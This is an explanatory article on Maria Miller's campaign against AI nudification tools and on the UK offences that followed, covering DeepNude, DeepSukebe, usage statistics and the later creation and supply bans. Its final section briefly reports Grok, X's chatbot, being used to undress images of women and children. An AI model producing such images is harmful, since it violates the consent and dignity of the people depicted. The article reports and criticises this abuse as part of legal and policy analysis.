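# Maria Miller's campaign to ban nudification apps and regulate AI image tools

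## Who Maria Miller is and what nudification tools do

Maria Miller is a British Conservative politician who represented Basingstoke in the House of Commons from 2005 to 2024. In August 2021 she called for Parliament to consider a ban on nudification tools, which use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image. England and Wales then had no offence aimed at fake nude images of adults. Over the next three years Miller pressed ministers to make it a crime to create or share such images, and to hold the software's developers responsible. The campaign grew out of her earlier campaign against posting real nude photographs of others online without their consent.

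### Miller's career and the 2015 offence

Miller worked in advertising, marketing and public relations before entering Parliament. UK Parliament's career page, *Dame Maria Miller*, lists her as culture secretary from September 2012 to April 2014; for most of that time she was also minister for women and equalities. She traces her views on regulation to a 2014 visit to technology companies in Silicon Valley. In an April 2022 speech, printed in Hansard's *Online Safety Bill* (2022), she recalled that online moderation was "almost completely absent" at the time, and that she "rapidly concluded" that only regulation would change this. She thought the Online Safety Bill, which gave online services duties to deal with illegal content, grew out of those meetings. She was speaking eight years after the visit, and many other people contributed to the bill.

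Maria Miller resigned from the cabinet in April 2014 after a dispute over her parliamentary expenses. Two months later, on 19 June, she opened a short Commons debate on what people then called revenge pornography. She described a growing problem of women finding sexually explicit pictures of themselves on dedicated websites (Hansard, *Revenge Pornography Debate*, 2014). A constituent had prompted her, though her accounts differ on who it was. In one statement she described a young woman in Basingstoke who had seen the effect on a friend, while in a 2021 release she described a constituent who was herself a victim.

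In *We need new a new law on ‘revenge pornography’*, Miller (2014) called for a new sexual offence to sit beside voyeurism in the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Parliament instead created the offence in section 33 of the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, which made it a crime to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without the consent of the person shown and with the intention of causing that person distress. The maximum sentence was two years in prison. Others also helped bring about the change. Open Rights Group's *Revenge porn* lists an earlier Liberal Democrat amendment as well as the one that Chris Grayling, the justice secretary, announced in October 2014. A later justice minister, James Cartlidge, nonetheless told the Commons that the offence came about "much as a result of" Miller's campaigning.

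The 2015 Act did not cover fake images. Under section 35, a picture does not count as private and sexual if only an alteration makes it so, which excludes a nudified holiday photograph. It also does not count if only an alteration places the person in a sexual scene, which excludes a face pasted into pornography. Miller, who said she had been involved in drafting the law, told MPs in December 2021 that it "specifically excludes altered or photoshopped images and videos" (Hansard, 2021). This is slightly too broad, because the Act still covered a genuine private nude that somebody had retouched, but it was true of the images she was worried about. She raised the case of a woman named Helen, who discovered in 2019 that a pornographic website was inviting its users to merge her face with violent sexual images. Some of the source pictures came from her social media and showed her pregnant. The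 police told her that they could take no action.

Miller chaired the Women and Equalities Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examines the government's record on equality, from June 2015 to January 2020. She lost her seat at the July 2024 general election and in January 2025 became the first independent chair of the Chartered Institute of Public Relations (CIPR), the industry's professional body. She appears to have said nothing in public about AI-made nude images since leaving Parliament, so the campaign described here belongs to her years as an MP. When CIPR (2024) announced her appointment, she listed "the responsible use of AI" in public relations among her priorities. *Dame Maria Miller* (2025), an interview in the institute's magazine, Influence, mentions AI only as one of several things that are moving fast.

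### What the tools take in and give out

A nudification tool takes one ordinary photograph of a person, such as a picture from social media, and returns a version in which that person appears naked, usually within seconds. DeepNude, the 2019 program that made the idea widely known, used image translation, in which software learns from many example pictures how to convert one kind of image into another. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a study by the Amsterdam security company Deeptrace, reported that DeepNude's developers had trained it only on images of women and that it could not produce nude images of men.

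A photograph does not show what is under a person's clothes, so the software generates a plausible but made-up body based on the images it was trained on. Miller described the process as using "an extensive database of pornographic images", which is a fair description of the training, though the software does not paste in a body from an existing image.

A face swap, by contrast, starts with existing pornography and puts the victim's face on a performer's body. Miller used "deepfake" only for this technique and treated nudification as separate. In common usage the word covers both, because it means any realistic image, video or recording of a person that someone has made or altered with AI. Face swapping also required more material. One service that Ajder and colleagues found in 2019 required 250 photographs of the target and took two days, whereas DeepNude processed a single photograph in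 30 seconds.

The number of photographs a tool needed determined who could become a victim, because few people other than celebrities had hundreds of usable pictures online, while almost everybody had one. Miller wrote in *AI Regulation*, her 2023 reply to the government's white paper on AI, that a convincing fake had needed hundreds of photographs in 2019 but now needed one. This is right for face swaps, but nudification had needed only one photograph from the start, although the early results were much cruder.

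### From DeepNude to DeepSukebe

DeepNude's website opened on 23 June 2019. Four days later the online magazine Motherboard published a critical article, and the resulting rush of visitors knocked the site offline in less than a day. Its creators then withdrew the program, saying the world was not ready for it. They reported that the site received 545,162 visits that month. In July they sold the business to an anonymous buyer for $30,000.

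The withdrawal did little to stop the software from spreading. Ajder and colleagues found people repackaging it and sharing it through code repositories and file-sharing sites, and two new services selling what they called an improved version. The original developers had also made the source code public, according to the BBC's *MP Maria Miller wants AI 'nudifying' tool banned*, and many later tools used it.

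DeepSukebe, a website that appeared in 2020, seems not to have been one of them. Its anonymous operators said they had built their own algorithm, and an analyst told the BBC that this put it "years ahead of the competition". So when the Law Gazette traces a line from DeepNude through DeepSukebe to Miller's call for a ban, the continuity lies in the demand for such pictures more than in the code. DeepSukebe, too, worked only on women. A reporter's account in HuffPost's *A Powerful New Deepfake Tool Has Digitally Undressed Thousands Of Women* says that the site, given a photograph of a man, added breasts and a vulva. (HuffPost withheld the site's name, but the launch year and slogan match DeepSukebe's, and Miller later attached HuffPost's traffic figure to DeepSukebe by name.)

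Much of its growth came from a referral scheme. Users could make one free picture every two hours, and could skip the wait by paying in cryptocurrency or getting other people to click on a personal link. Thousands of them posted these links on Twitter, Reddit, Telegram and elsewhere, sometimes beside photographs of the colleagues, classmates or former partners they had chosen to undress. The site's hosting company cut it off after HuffPost contacted them, but the site was back within a day with a new host.

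This tool was in the news when Miller told the BBC in August 2021 that Parliament should have the chance to debate whether to outlaw sexual images "generated digitally without consent". She also said that developers of the software were complicit in a serious crime.

Fortune (2023) reported that Graphika, a company that studies online networks, had linked a surge in undressing apps to the release of open-source diffusion models. Anyone can download and adapt these image generators for free, and their output looked far more realistic than the often blurry fakes of earlier years. Indicator (2025) recounts that in 2023, girls in the UK and at least eight other countries found that male classmates had made fake nudes of them.

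### The figures Miller cited

Miller supported her case with several statistics. All can be traced to a source, but none measures the number of fake nude images or how many people in the UK used a nudification tool or were harmed by one.

In August, the BBC reported that DeepSukebe had received "more than five million" visits in June 2021, an estimate it credited to an unnamed analyst. One person may account for several visits, and a visitor may leave without making a picture.

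The figure of 38 million hits came from HuffPost, which counted them from the start of 2021 until it published its article in August. Miller was therefore accurate when she told the Commons that the site had received them in the first seven months of the year. Her 2023 reply to the white paper gave the same number as the total for 2021, which would be correct only if the site received no hits after the article appeared. HuffPost did not define a hit, but 38 million over seven months is about 5.4 million a month, close to the BBC's estimate of visits. In the month before the article, the most traffic came from the United States, followed by Thailand, Taiwan, Germany and China.

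Miller's claim that 96% of deepfakes are pornographic goes back to the Deeptrace study, which counted videos and not the still images that nudification tools produce. In June and July 2019, Ajder and colleagues counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 13,254 of them on websites devoted to deepfake pornography and 802 on mainstream pornographic sites. Their method may have raised the percentage. A YouTube search for "deepfake" returned too many videos that were merely about deepfakes, so the researchers looked mainly at dedicated channels and probably missed harmless deepfakes posted elsewhere. The figure was more than two years old when Miller used it in the Commons.

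The same study found that every pornographic deepfake it analysed showed a woman. Miller quoted this correctly in 2021, but in 2023 she gave the share as 99%, which was the study's figure for subjects who worked in entertainment. Newer evidence also shows mostly women, but some men. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched for sexual deepfakes of 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 women (about one in fourteen) and nine men (about one in five hundred) depicted in such material or associated with it.

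The 87% rise in helpline cases is the weakest fit because it provides little evidence about nudification. The Revenge Porn Helpline, the British service for victims of intimate image abuse (taking, making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of someone without consent), reported in *2020 Hindsight* that it had helped 1,681 people in 2019 and 3,146 in 2020. These were people whose private images others had shared, or who faced threats and blackmail, and the helpline gave no separate number for AI-made pictures. Part of the increase came from sextortion, in which criminals obtain sexual images and demand money; three-quarters of those victims were men. In December 2021 Miller told MPs that reports had grown by almost 90% "in the past 12 months", but that rise was from 2019 to 2020. The next year's rise was about 40%, according to figures Miller gave in a later release. The helpline's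 numbers are good evidence that intimate image abuse as a whole was growing, at least among people who sought help.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based research organisation, identified 181 websites where users could upload pictures of real people and generate nude images or videos from them. ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the sites had a combined audience of over 40 million unique visitors a month, 9 million of them on the most popular site. On 1 April 2026, 163 of the sites appeared to be accessible from the UK, and only two of those checked that users were adults. ISD had earlier found 31 sites with 20.7 million visits in May 2025, 4 million of them to the largest site.

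DeepSukebe had five million visits in one month of 2021, so judging by these numbers, the main change since then appears to be that there are more such sites. The two ISD studies can't be used to measure growth, because they covered different sites and one counted visits while the other counted visitors. The 2026 total may also include people who visited a face-swapping or image-editing site for innocent purposes. ISD did not estimate how many fake nudes the sites produce.

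### The campaign by date

- **19 June 2014:** Miller opens a Commons debate on revenge pornography.
- **April 2015:** The offence of disclosing private sexual images with intent to cause distress comes into force, without covering fakes.
- **August 2021:** Miller tells the BBC that it is time to consider banning nudification tools.
- **26 October 2021:** She gives evidence to MPs on online harms, in the session published as House of Commons' *Online safety and online harms* (2021).
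- **2 December 2021:** She leads a Commons debate on deepfakes and nudification.
- **19 April 2022:** She repeats the call for a ban in the debate on the Online Safety Bill.
- **November 2022:** She secures amendments to the bill against sharing intimate images without consent, deepfakes included, according to a release from Maria Miller.
- **2023:** She asks the government, in her reply to its AI white paper, to criminalise making such images as well.
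- **July 2024:** She loses her seat in the general election.

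## Making it a crime to create or share a fake nude image

On 2 December 2021, Miller argued in the Commons that people who make and share fake nudes should be prosecuted. She had secured an adjournment debate, a short slot at the end of the day in which one MP raises a subject and a minister replies, with no vote. The debate lasted 28 minutes, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2021), a website that republishes parliamentary records.

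### The debate of December 2021

Miller's main argument was about consent. Offline, the criminal law punishes people who do something sexual to a person without their consent. She regarded creating a nudified image as a sexual act too, done without the consent of the woman in the picture. She therefore wanted new sex offences of taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent.

The most disputable claim is that making a fake nude image is something done to the person it shows, since the maker never touches her and she may never find out. Miller relied mainly on the harm to victims. She quoted a woman she called Alana, whose account came from research by Clare McGlynn, a professor at Durham University. Alana felt violated both by the perpetrator and by a society that did not recognise the harm. But someone had circulated her images widely, so her testimony supports making it a crime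 to share such images more than making it a crime to create them.

Miller also wanted one broad law. Parliament had created a series of narrow offences, each with its own list of forbidden motives, and people whose actions fell outside all of them went unpunished. For example, taking a picture up a woman's skirt was a crime, but taking one down her blouse was not. Miller compared this way of legislating to "whack-a-mole".

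Miller's clearest example of a gap in the law was a picture shared as a joke. Suppose a man posts a real nude photograph of a former girlfriend in a group chat to amuse his friends. The 2015 offence required prosecutors to prove that he meant to distress her, so it did not apply if he only wanted a laugh, however much distress he caused. The voyeurism offence covered recording someone for sexual gratification, but not sharing the picture. A 2021 amendment covered threats to share, but he had made no threat. If the picture was nudified, the 2015 offence did not apply whatever his motive.

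Miller said the man could share the picture legally, which may be a slight overstatement. The Communications Act 2003 made it an offence to send a grossly offensive or indecent message over a public network, even if the sender did not intend to distress anyone. But the offence concerned the content of the message and did not treat the woman as the victim of a sexual wrong.

James Cartlidge, the justice minister who replied, said that existing law could deal with most cases. For images of children it was already strict: making a fake indecent photograph of a child carried up to ten years in prison, and possessing one up to five. For adults he listed several offences that might apply to sharing:

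- **Controlling or coercive behaviour** could cover a man who posted fakes of his partner or former partner.
- **Malicious communications** covered indecent or false messages sent to cause distress or anxiety.
- **Harassment** had already led to a conviction in a case where someone put clothed photographs of a colleague on a pornographic site beside pictures of women with a similar build.

Cartlidge added that websites were acting voluntarily. Pornhub, Twitter and Reddit had announced bans on deepfakes, and Facebook was using AI to find intimate pictures shared without permission. The Online Safety Bill would also let Ofcom, the communications regulator, fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of their turnover. Cartlidge defended the piecemeal growth of the law, saying that individual campaigns built momentum for specific offences, as Gina Martin's had for the upskirting offence. The government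 had already asked the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, to examine intimate images, including deepfakes. The commission was due to report in spring 2022, and Cartlidge thought it wrong to add more offences before then.

Waiting a few months for expert advice was reasonable. The claim about existing law was weaker. Cartlidge stressed that sharing a fake "may" be an offence "in some circumstances", and the police had told Helen, the woman whose case Miller raised, that they could do nothing. Cartlidge's examples for adults all concerned posting, sending or harassing, so none applied if a man made a fake nude of a colleague and kept it on his phone.

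### The Law Commission's review

The Law Commission published its report on 7 July 2022, after receiving 354 written responses to its consultation. It agreed with Miller that the law was a patchwork. Its summary, *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), found that the existing offences did not cover people who took or shared intimate images for a laugh, for money or for no particular reason. They also did not cover sharing a sexual deepfake, even when the sharer meant to cause distress.

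The Commission proposed a "base" offence of taking or sharing an intimate image. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant acted intentionally, that the person shown did not consent, and that the defendant did not reasonably believe that the person had consented. The defendant's motive would not matter. More than 300 respondents supported the offence. The maximum sentence would be six months. A defendant who could prove a reasonable excuse, such as gathering evidence of a crime, would have a defence.

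Motive would matter only for more serious offences, which would carry maximum sentences of two or three years. One would cover taking or sharing an image to humiliate, alarm or distress the victim, another would cover doing so for someone's sexual gratification, and a third would cover threatening to share an image. The Commission also recommended lifelong anonymity for victims and help giving evidence, such as screens or a video link.

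The Law Commission's project page, *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*, confirms that the offences of sharing intimate images and threatening to share them should cover altered images, including nudified ones. But the Commission advised against making it a crime to create them.

*Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse* (Allen, 2022) traced the Commission's reasoning through the full report. The Commission accepted that making a sexual deepfake violates the subject's sexual autonomy, but it thought the serious harm came from sharing the image, and that a person who did not know the image existed suffered little or no harm. It considered secretly photographing a naked person different because that invaded their privacy in a more tangible way, whether or not they knew. Given the lower harm of making a deepfake, the Commission concluded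 that a making offence would restrict the maker's freedom of expression too much.

Allen thought the Commission was inconsistent, because it had recommended elsewhere that prosecutors should not have to prove actual harm, which implies that the act itself is the wrong. The two positions are compatible, since lawmakers can ban something because it usually causes harm without requiring proof of harm in every case. Allen's point about risk is harder to answer. Whoever makes the picture exposes the victim, without asking her, to the risk that a hacker may leak it or that the maker may decide to share it. Allen also noted that the law already punished making indecent images of children, even if nobody shared them.

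### From Miller's amendments to the 2023 Act

In November 2022 Miller tabled seven amendments to the Online Safety Bill, six of them about intimate images. They followed the Law Commission closely. According to a release from Maria Miller, they would have created:

- a base offence of sharing an intimate image without consent, with up to six months in prison;
- three graver offences, with up to three years each: sharing to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, sharing for sexual gratification, and threatening to share, even if the image did not exist;
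- anonymity for victims;
- special measures in court, such as screens and video evidence.

The seventh would have directed money from Ofcom's fines to organisations that support victims.

The amendments covered deepfakes and nudified images, but only when somebody shared or threatened to share them. Miller still wanted a law against making them, and later explained that this was outside the bill's scope. In her *Speech tackling intimate image abuse through Online Safety Bill*, she complained that successive ministers had been encouraging about the need to change the law but had not drafted anything.

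The government had already promised, on 25 November 2022, to carry out the Law Commission's recommendations. In 2023 it laid its own amendments in the House of Lords, which Maria Miller described as reflecting those she had tabled. The two sets were similar, but both came from the same report, so the similarity does not show how much her drafting influenced the government's. It is easier to credit her persistence, since she had been raising the subject for nine years.

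The bill became the Online Safety Act on 26 October 2023. *Sharing or threatening to share intimate photograph or film* applies the Act's sharing offence to a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state. The College of Policing's *Sharing photographs or film of people in an intimate state* explains to officers that the words "appears to show" bring in deepfakes. The offences came into force on 31 January 2024 and replaced the 2015 offence.

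The man who shares the picture in the group chat now commits a crime, whether it is real or nudified. His motive can make the offence more serious, but he can no longer avoid conviction by saying it was a joke. Miller had proposed a three-year maximum sentence for the more serious offences, but Parliament set it at two years.

Someone who made a fake but showed it to nobody still committed no offence under the Act. When the bill passed, Maria Miller said she was "especially proud" of the new offences but that there was more to do on making and taking images.

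### Consent or motive: the dispute over clause 86

The next opportunity was the Criminal Justice Bill, which the government introduced in November 2023. It included offences of taking intimate images without consent, but nothing on making fake ones. Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Justice Bill Debate* (2023) records that Miller nonetheless praised the bill at its second reading, its first full Commons debate. In January 2024, while a committee of MPs was examining the bill, Labour tried to add an offence of making fake intimate images. Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Justice Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2024) records that Vera Baird, a former victims' commissioner, had told the committee that such use of deepfakes "needs making unlawful". The government rejected Labour's proposal, then proposed its own version in May.

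This was new clause 86, which Laura Farris, the safeguarding minister, presented to the Commons on 15 May 2024. The clause, as printed in UK Parliament's *Criminal Justice Bill (Report Stage Decisions)* (2024), made it a crime to create a fake sexual image of an adult without consent, if the maker did so either to cause that person alarm, distress or humiliation or for someone's sexual gratification. The only penalty was a fine.

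Miller objected that a person's lack of consent should be enough. Farris replied, correctly, that the clause already included consent, but prosecutors would also have had to prove a motive. Miller had thought the Online Safety Act settled this argument, and could not see why making an image should need a different test from sharing one.

Miller gave several reasons for dropping the motive test. Some people made these images for money, for fun, for their friends or to add to a collection, and a good lawyer might use that to get them acquitted. Motive is also hard to prove. The Law Commission had warned two years earlier that prosecutions might fail, or never start, for lack of evidence about what the defendant wanted. Miller added that most sexual offences do not require a motive.

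Parts of her speech made the clause sound narrower than it was. At one point she told MPs that prosecutors would have to prove an intention to cause alarm, distress or humiliation. She left out sexual gratification, though she mentioned it soon afterwards. That motive would have covered many people who made fake nude images, and might have covered some who made them for money, because the clause included images made for another person's gratification. The clearest gap was for images made as a joke. A man who nudified a colleague's holiday photograph to amuse himself, with no sexual purpose and no wish to upset her, would have committed no offence.

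Farris defended the clause as a first step, saying that no government had done this before and that an "iterative approach" made sense. Ministers were already going further than the Law Commission, which had advised against any creation offence, because they saw making such images as a gateway to more serious offending. Farris acknowledged that the offence might criminalise young people, particularly teenage boys. For that reason, creating an image would not lead to prison or the sex offenders register unless the offender also shared it.

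The worry about teenagers was a good reason for a light penalty but a poor one for the motive test. Under clause 86, a boy who used an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate out of sexual curiosity would have been guilty, while one who did it for a laugh might not have been. The Law Commission's advice did not support the test either. The Commission had opposed making it a crime to create such images, but the new offences it did recommend included a basic one that applied regardless of motive.

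Miller suggested fixing clause 86 by either extending the base offence in the Online Safety Act to making images or rewriting the clause so that it depended on consent. She said the chair of the Justice Committee agreed with her. At the end of the debate Farris promised to consider removing the motive test, and MPs added the clause to the bill unchanged.

A week later the prime minister called a general election, and the bill fell because Parliament had not yet passed it. John McDonnell, a Labour MP, had predicted during the debate that it would not become law.

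### Baroness Owen's bill and the 2025 offence

After Miller lost her seat at that election, Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, introduced the Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill in the House of Lords in September 2024. It would have made it a crime to create a sexually explicit image of someone without their consent, or to ask another person to create one, whatever the motive. It was a private member's bill, not a government one, and it did not become law.

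Owen then pursued the same aims through the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill. Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* reports that the Ministry of Justice announced plans in January 2025 to criminalise both creating and requesting fake nude images. The Lords agreed an amendment to the bill on 5 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act enter into force*. The bill became law on 19 June.

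Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) makes a person guilty if three things are true:

1. They intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another person. This is an image that looks like a photograph or film and appears to show an adult in an intimate state.
2. The other person does not consent.
3. They do not reasonably believe that the other person consents.

The offence does not require intent to cause distress or humiliation, or a purpose of sexual gratification, so a man who nudifies a colleague's holiday photograph as a joke is now guilty even if he shows it to nobody. Retouching a genuine nude is not an offence under this section if it adds no new intimate content and no new person. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse, and ministers must review how that defence is working within two years of the offence taking effect. The maximum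 sentence is currently six months in prison, a fine or both.

It is a separate offence to ask someone to create a fake nude image, even if nobody makes it and even if the person asked is abroad. For example, someone who posts a classmate's photograph in a forum and asks strangers to make a fake nude of her commits a crime by posting the request.

Both offences took effect on 6 February 2026 under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026), which a justice minister signed on 15 January. They began more than seven months after the Act became law. When a member of the House of Lords asked about the delay, the government replied that ministers needed time to manage the effects of the change, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026). The law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* instead attributes the start to the controversy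 over sexualised pictures of people made with Grok, the AI tool on the social network X. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove that the government would otherwise have waited longer.

The Act makes lack of consent the test for the offence, as Miller had argued against Farris. It goes beyond clause 86 by allowing a prison sentence and by covering intimate images as well as sexually explicit ones. The offence is in the Sexual Offences Act 2003, as Miller had wanted. Unlike the sharing offence, it has no more serious version for people who make an image to humiliate someone. Prosecutors must bring a case both within six months of having enough evidence and within three years of the image's creation. A victim like Helen, who learned of her pictures only after they had been online for years, might find out too late for the maker to be prosecuted for creating them.

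Miller had also asked for one comprehensive law on taking, making and sharing intimate images. Parliament instead passed three Acts, which all added their offences to the Sexual Offences Act. The last, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), received Royal Assent in April 2026. It creates offences of taking a real intimate photograph without consent and of supplying nudification tools. The taking offence was not yet in force in July.

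## Banning the tools and holding developers responsible

The offences of making and sharing fake nudes apply to people who use nudification tools, but Miller wanted the law to cover developers too. In August 2021 she told the BBC that software providers who develop this technology are "complicit in a very serious crime", and that the law should require them to design their products to prevent it.

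### The case against developers

As a legal claim, "complicit" did not fit the law in 2021. English law normally treats people as accomplices only if they meant to help or encourage a crime, and making a fake nude of an adult was not yet a crime. The moral argument is much stronger, because the developers could foresee how people would use their tools. DeepNude's creators had admitted that the probability of people misusing it was "very high", and DeepSukebe's stated mission was to "make all men's dreams come true".

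The BBC also spoke to Ivan Bravo, the developer of another nudification tool. Bravo conceded that such creations "are not ethical", mainly because of how people were using them. But he thought it had been only a matter of time before somebody built one, and he hoped to find legal and ethical uses. Developers have a poor excuse if they say somebody else would have built the tool anyway, but that likelihood does affect whether a ban can work, since copies of DeepNude spread after its creators withdrew it. Legitimate uses are a more awkward problem, because an adult might want a fake nude of themselves.

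Miller's statements ran together three demands, each of which needs a different law:

- Outlaw the use of the software, by making it a crime to create or share the images. This is what she said in 2021 that Parliament should have the chance to debate.
- Outlaw the software, so that making or selling it is a crime even if no customer has yet produced a picture. The BBC reported that she thought it was time to consider this.
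- Require safe design, so that developers have to build in protection against misuse.

Banning the software makes sense for a site like DeepSukebe, whose only function was to make fake nude images of women. A safe-design rule would not work there, because the site would have had almost no use if it refused to undress women without their consent. Such a rule is better suited to a general-purpose tool, such as an image editor, which has many lawful uses and which few people would want to ban outright.

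By April 2022 Miller had settled on a ban. She told the Commons that nudification software was commercially available and should be banned, adding, "It has been in South Korea and Taiwan" (Hansard). She named no statute, and she appears to have been wrong about both countries. South Korea changed its law in 2020 to punish people who distribute sexual deepfakes or make them in order to distribute them. Because that law covers images rather than software, it was a good precedent for the offences that England lacked on making and sharing, but not for a ban on tools. Taiwan did not pass a comparable offence until January 2023.

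### The question in the Online Safety Bill committee

On 7 June 2022 a committee of MPs began examining the Online Safety Bill line by line. Alex Davies-Jones, who led for Labour, cited DeepNude as an example of how AI might change pornography, though she dated it to 2016 and thought it was defunct. Miller then said she was "unclear whether the Bill would outlaw such software", and asked the minister, Chris Philp, whether it fell within the bill's scope and what he would do about it if it did not.

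Philp did not address the point, and his full reply in Hansard's *Online Safety Bill (Fifth sitting)* (2022) does not mention nudification. It covers online games, app stores, media literacy, Russian disinformation and scanning messages for child abuse images, the last of which he credited Miller with raising.

Some of his general remarks bear on her question. He called the bill "tech agnostic", meaning that it set duties for companies rather than naming technologies, so it would also apply to unforeseen inventions. He also said the bill covered any app that let users search, let them interact with one another, or conveyed pornography. A nudification app might have met the pornography condition, but the bill's rules for commercial pornography were meant to keep children from accessing it, so an app that checked its users' ages could have kept making fake nude images of adult women.

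Miller had not distinguished between software being covered by the bill and being outlawed by it. The bill gave Ofcom power over how services dealt with illegal content, and in June 2022 most fake nudes of adults were not illegal. Some nudification services might have been in scope, but the bill outlawed none of them.

She made no more progress on safe design. Two weeks earlier, when the committee took evidence from technology companies, she asked what changes their users would notice because of the bill. Katy Minshall of Twitter replied that it was hard to say until the definitions of harmful content existed. "So the bill is irrelevant to you," Miller said, according to Hansard. Minshall denied it, and Ben Bradley of TikTok said that his company was also waiting for the detail in Ofcom's codes of practice. Their answers were evasive, but they also point to a limit of design duties, which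 have little effect until a regulator specifies what a company must build.

### Watermarks and their limits

In 2023 the government asked for views on its AI white paper, including whether companies should have to disclose when they use AI. Miller replied that this would help. She proposed a mandatory digital watermark that software would automatically apply to every image it generated or modified with AI. She argued that people would soon be unable to tell real photographs from generated ones by looking.

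She acknowledged that a watermark would "at least verify that the image is not real" but would not necessarily remove some of the consequences for the woman pictured. Even if colleagues know from the watermark that a nude image of her is fake, she still has to work with people who have seen it.

Miller also conceded that developers who meant to obey the law would add the watermark, but that those with "nefarious motives" were unlikely to. She had already pointed out that DeepSukebe was not an innocent site that some users abused. The rule would therefore have failed on the sites that worried her most, even if it worked on respectable companies. She rightly concluded that making the images had to become a crime as well.

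Her reply ended with five recommendations for the government. They did not include a ban on nudification software, which she had called for in the Commons the year before. She gave no reason for leaving it out, but she may have done so because the white paper's questions were about transparency and redress.

### From considering a ban to passing one

In 2025 ministers were still saying they were actively considering a ban. On 18 December they committed to one as part of a strategy to halve violence against women and girls within a decade. According to IWF's *UK to ban deepfake AI 'nudification' apps* (2025), the ban would make it illegal to create or supply AI tools that let users seemingly remove someone's clothing from an image. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the government would not stand by "while technology is weaponised to abuse, humiliate and exploit" women and girls.

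Miller had by then been out of Parliament for 17 months, and others had taken up the demand. Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, had campaigned for a ban, as had the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed. In the House of Lords, Baroness Bertin, who had led a review of online pornography, tabled an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill.

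The government published its own clause on 23 February 2026. Two ministers explained it to the opposition in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), presenting it as a response to Bertin's amendment as well as to the December strategy. They did not mention Miller. Her 2021 interview came more than four years earlier, and it would be hard to show that it led to the clause, although the ministers' argument was close to hers. They wrote that the ban would target those who design and supply the tools and "profit from the profound distress" of victims.

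The clause was one of 532 amendments the Lords made to the bill, according to the House of Commons Library. MPs considered them on 14 April.

### What the supply offence covers

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds the offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 66I. A person commits it by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images" (fake nudes, as in the creation offence). A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. This covers a website that turns photographs into fake nudes on its own servers, even though its customers never receive any software. It also seems to cover a small file that adapts a free image generator to produce nudes of real people.

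The test of a thing's purpose is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied it for that use. Prosecutors do not have to prove what the developer privately intended, find a victim or show that any customer made a picture. The offence avoids the difficulty with Miller's word "complicit" because the developer commits a separate crime and is not treated as an accomplice to someone else's.

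The victim's lack of consent, which Miller had wanted at the centre of the law, is not part of this offence. Hanson and Levitt wrote that it would apply to apps, websites, AI models and bots "irrespective of whether they are used to generate consensual or non-consensual" images. Consent matters only in the main defence, which lets developers avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make images of someone without that person's consent.

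This is a heavy burden for a developer like Bravo who wants to serve consenting adults. They would probably have to check that the person in each photograph had agreed, and then persuade a court that the checks were good enough. But without such a rule, any nudification site could protect itself with a line in its terms of use asking customers to upload only pictures of themselves.

Further defences protect people who investigate or prosecute crime, the intelligence services, and Ofcom staff doing their online safety work. Internet service providers do not commit the offence merely by carrying data. A company that hosts a customer's files is also protected if it did not know that they contained a nudification tool and, on finding out, promptly removed the tool or cut off access to it. A host that ignored a warning like the one DeepSukebe's host received from journalists would lose this protection.

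The maximum sentence is three years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. The maximum prison term is six times that for a user who creates a fake nude. Offenders who receive at least 12 months also go on the sex offenders register.

If a company commits the offence with the "consent or connivance" of a director, manager or similar officer, that person is also guilty and faces the same punishment. A director who knew what the product was for and let the company sell it could be liable, but carelessness alone is not enough. In May 2022, Miller had asked witnesses whether the Online Safety Bill's powers over companies and their directors went far enough. Eva Hartshorn-Sanders, a witness who studied online hate, told her that personal liability had changed how companies behave in health and safety. Two days earlier, Lulu Freemont of techUK, a trade body, had warned that extending personal liability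 would have a chilling effect on small firms. The consent-or-connivance rule partly addresses Freemont's concern because it spares managers who did not know.

The offence has been in force since 29 June 2026. It applies in England and Wales, and to British nationals and companies that do the same thing abroad. (A separate offence in the same Act, for tools that generate child sexual abuse images, applies throughout the UK.) A foreigner who runs a site from another country would be harder to prosecute. Prosecutors would have to argue that supplying a customer in England counts as an act committed there, then identify the operator and bring them to court. Nobody publicly identified the people behind DeepSukebe.

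Section 99 does not make it a crime to possess a nudification tool. The Lords had also voted for a possession offence, but ministers opposed it, arguing that it would add little to their other measures. Someone with an undressing app on their phone therefore commits no offence under this section unless they pass it on, though they commit the creation offence if they use it on a person who has not agreed.

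### Grok and the general-purpose tool

The ban might miss general-purpose AI tools that can also make nude images. In January 2026, weeks after the December announcement, there were reports that people had used Grok, X's AI chatbot, to undress pictures of women and children. X first put the image feature behind a paywall. Kendall called that decision insulting, and a member of the House of Lords, quoted in Westminster Brief's *Social Media*, called it "the monetisation of abuse". X later blocked such images in countries where they are illegal, according to the Christian Institute's *UK Govt to criminalise 'disgusting' AI-generated nudes*.

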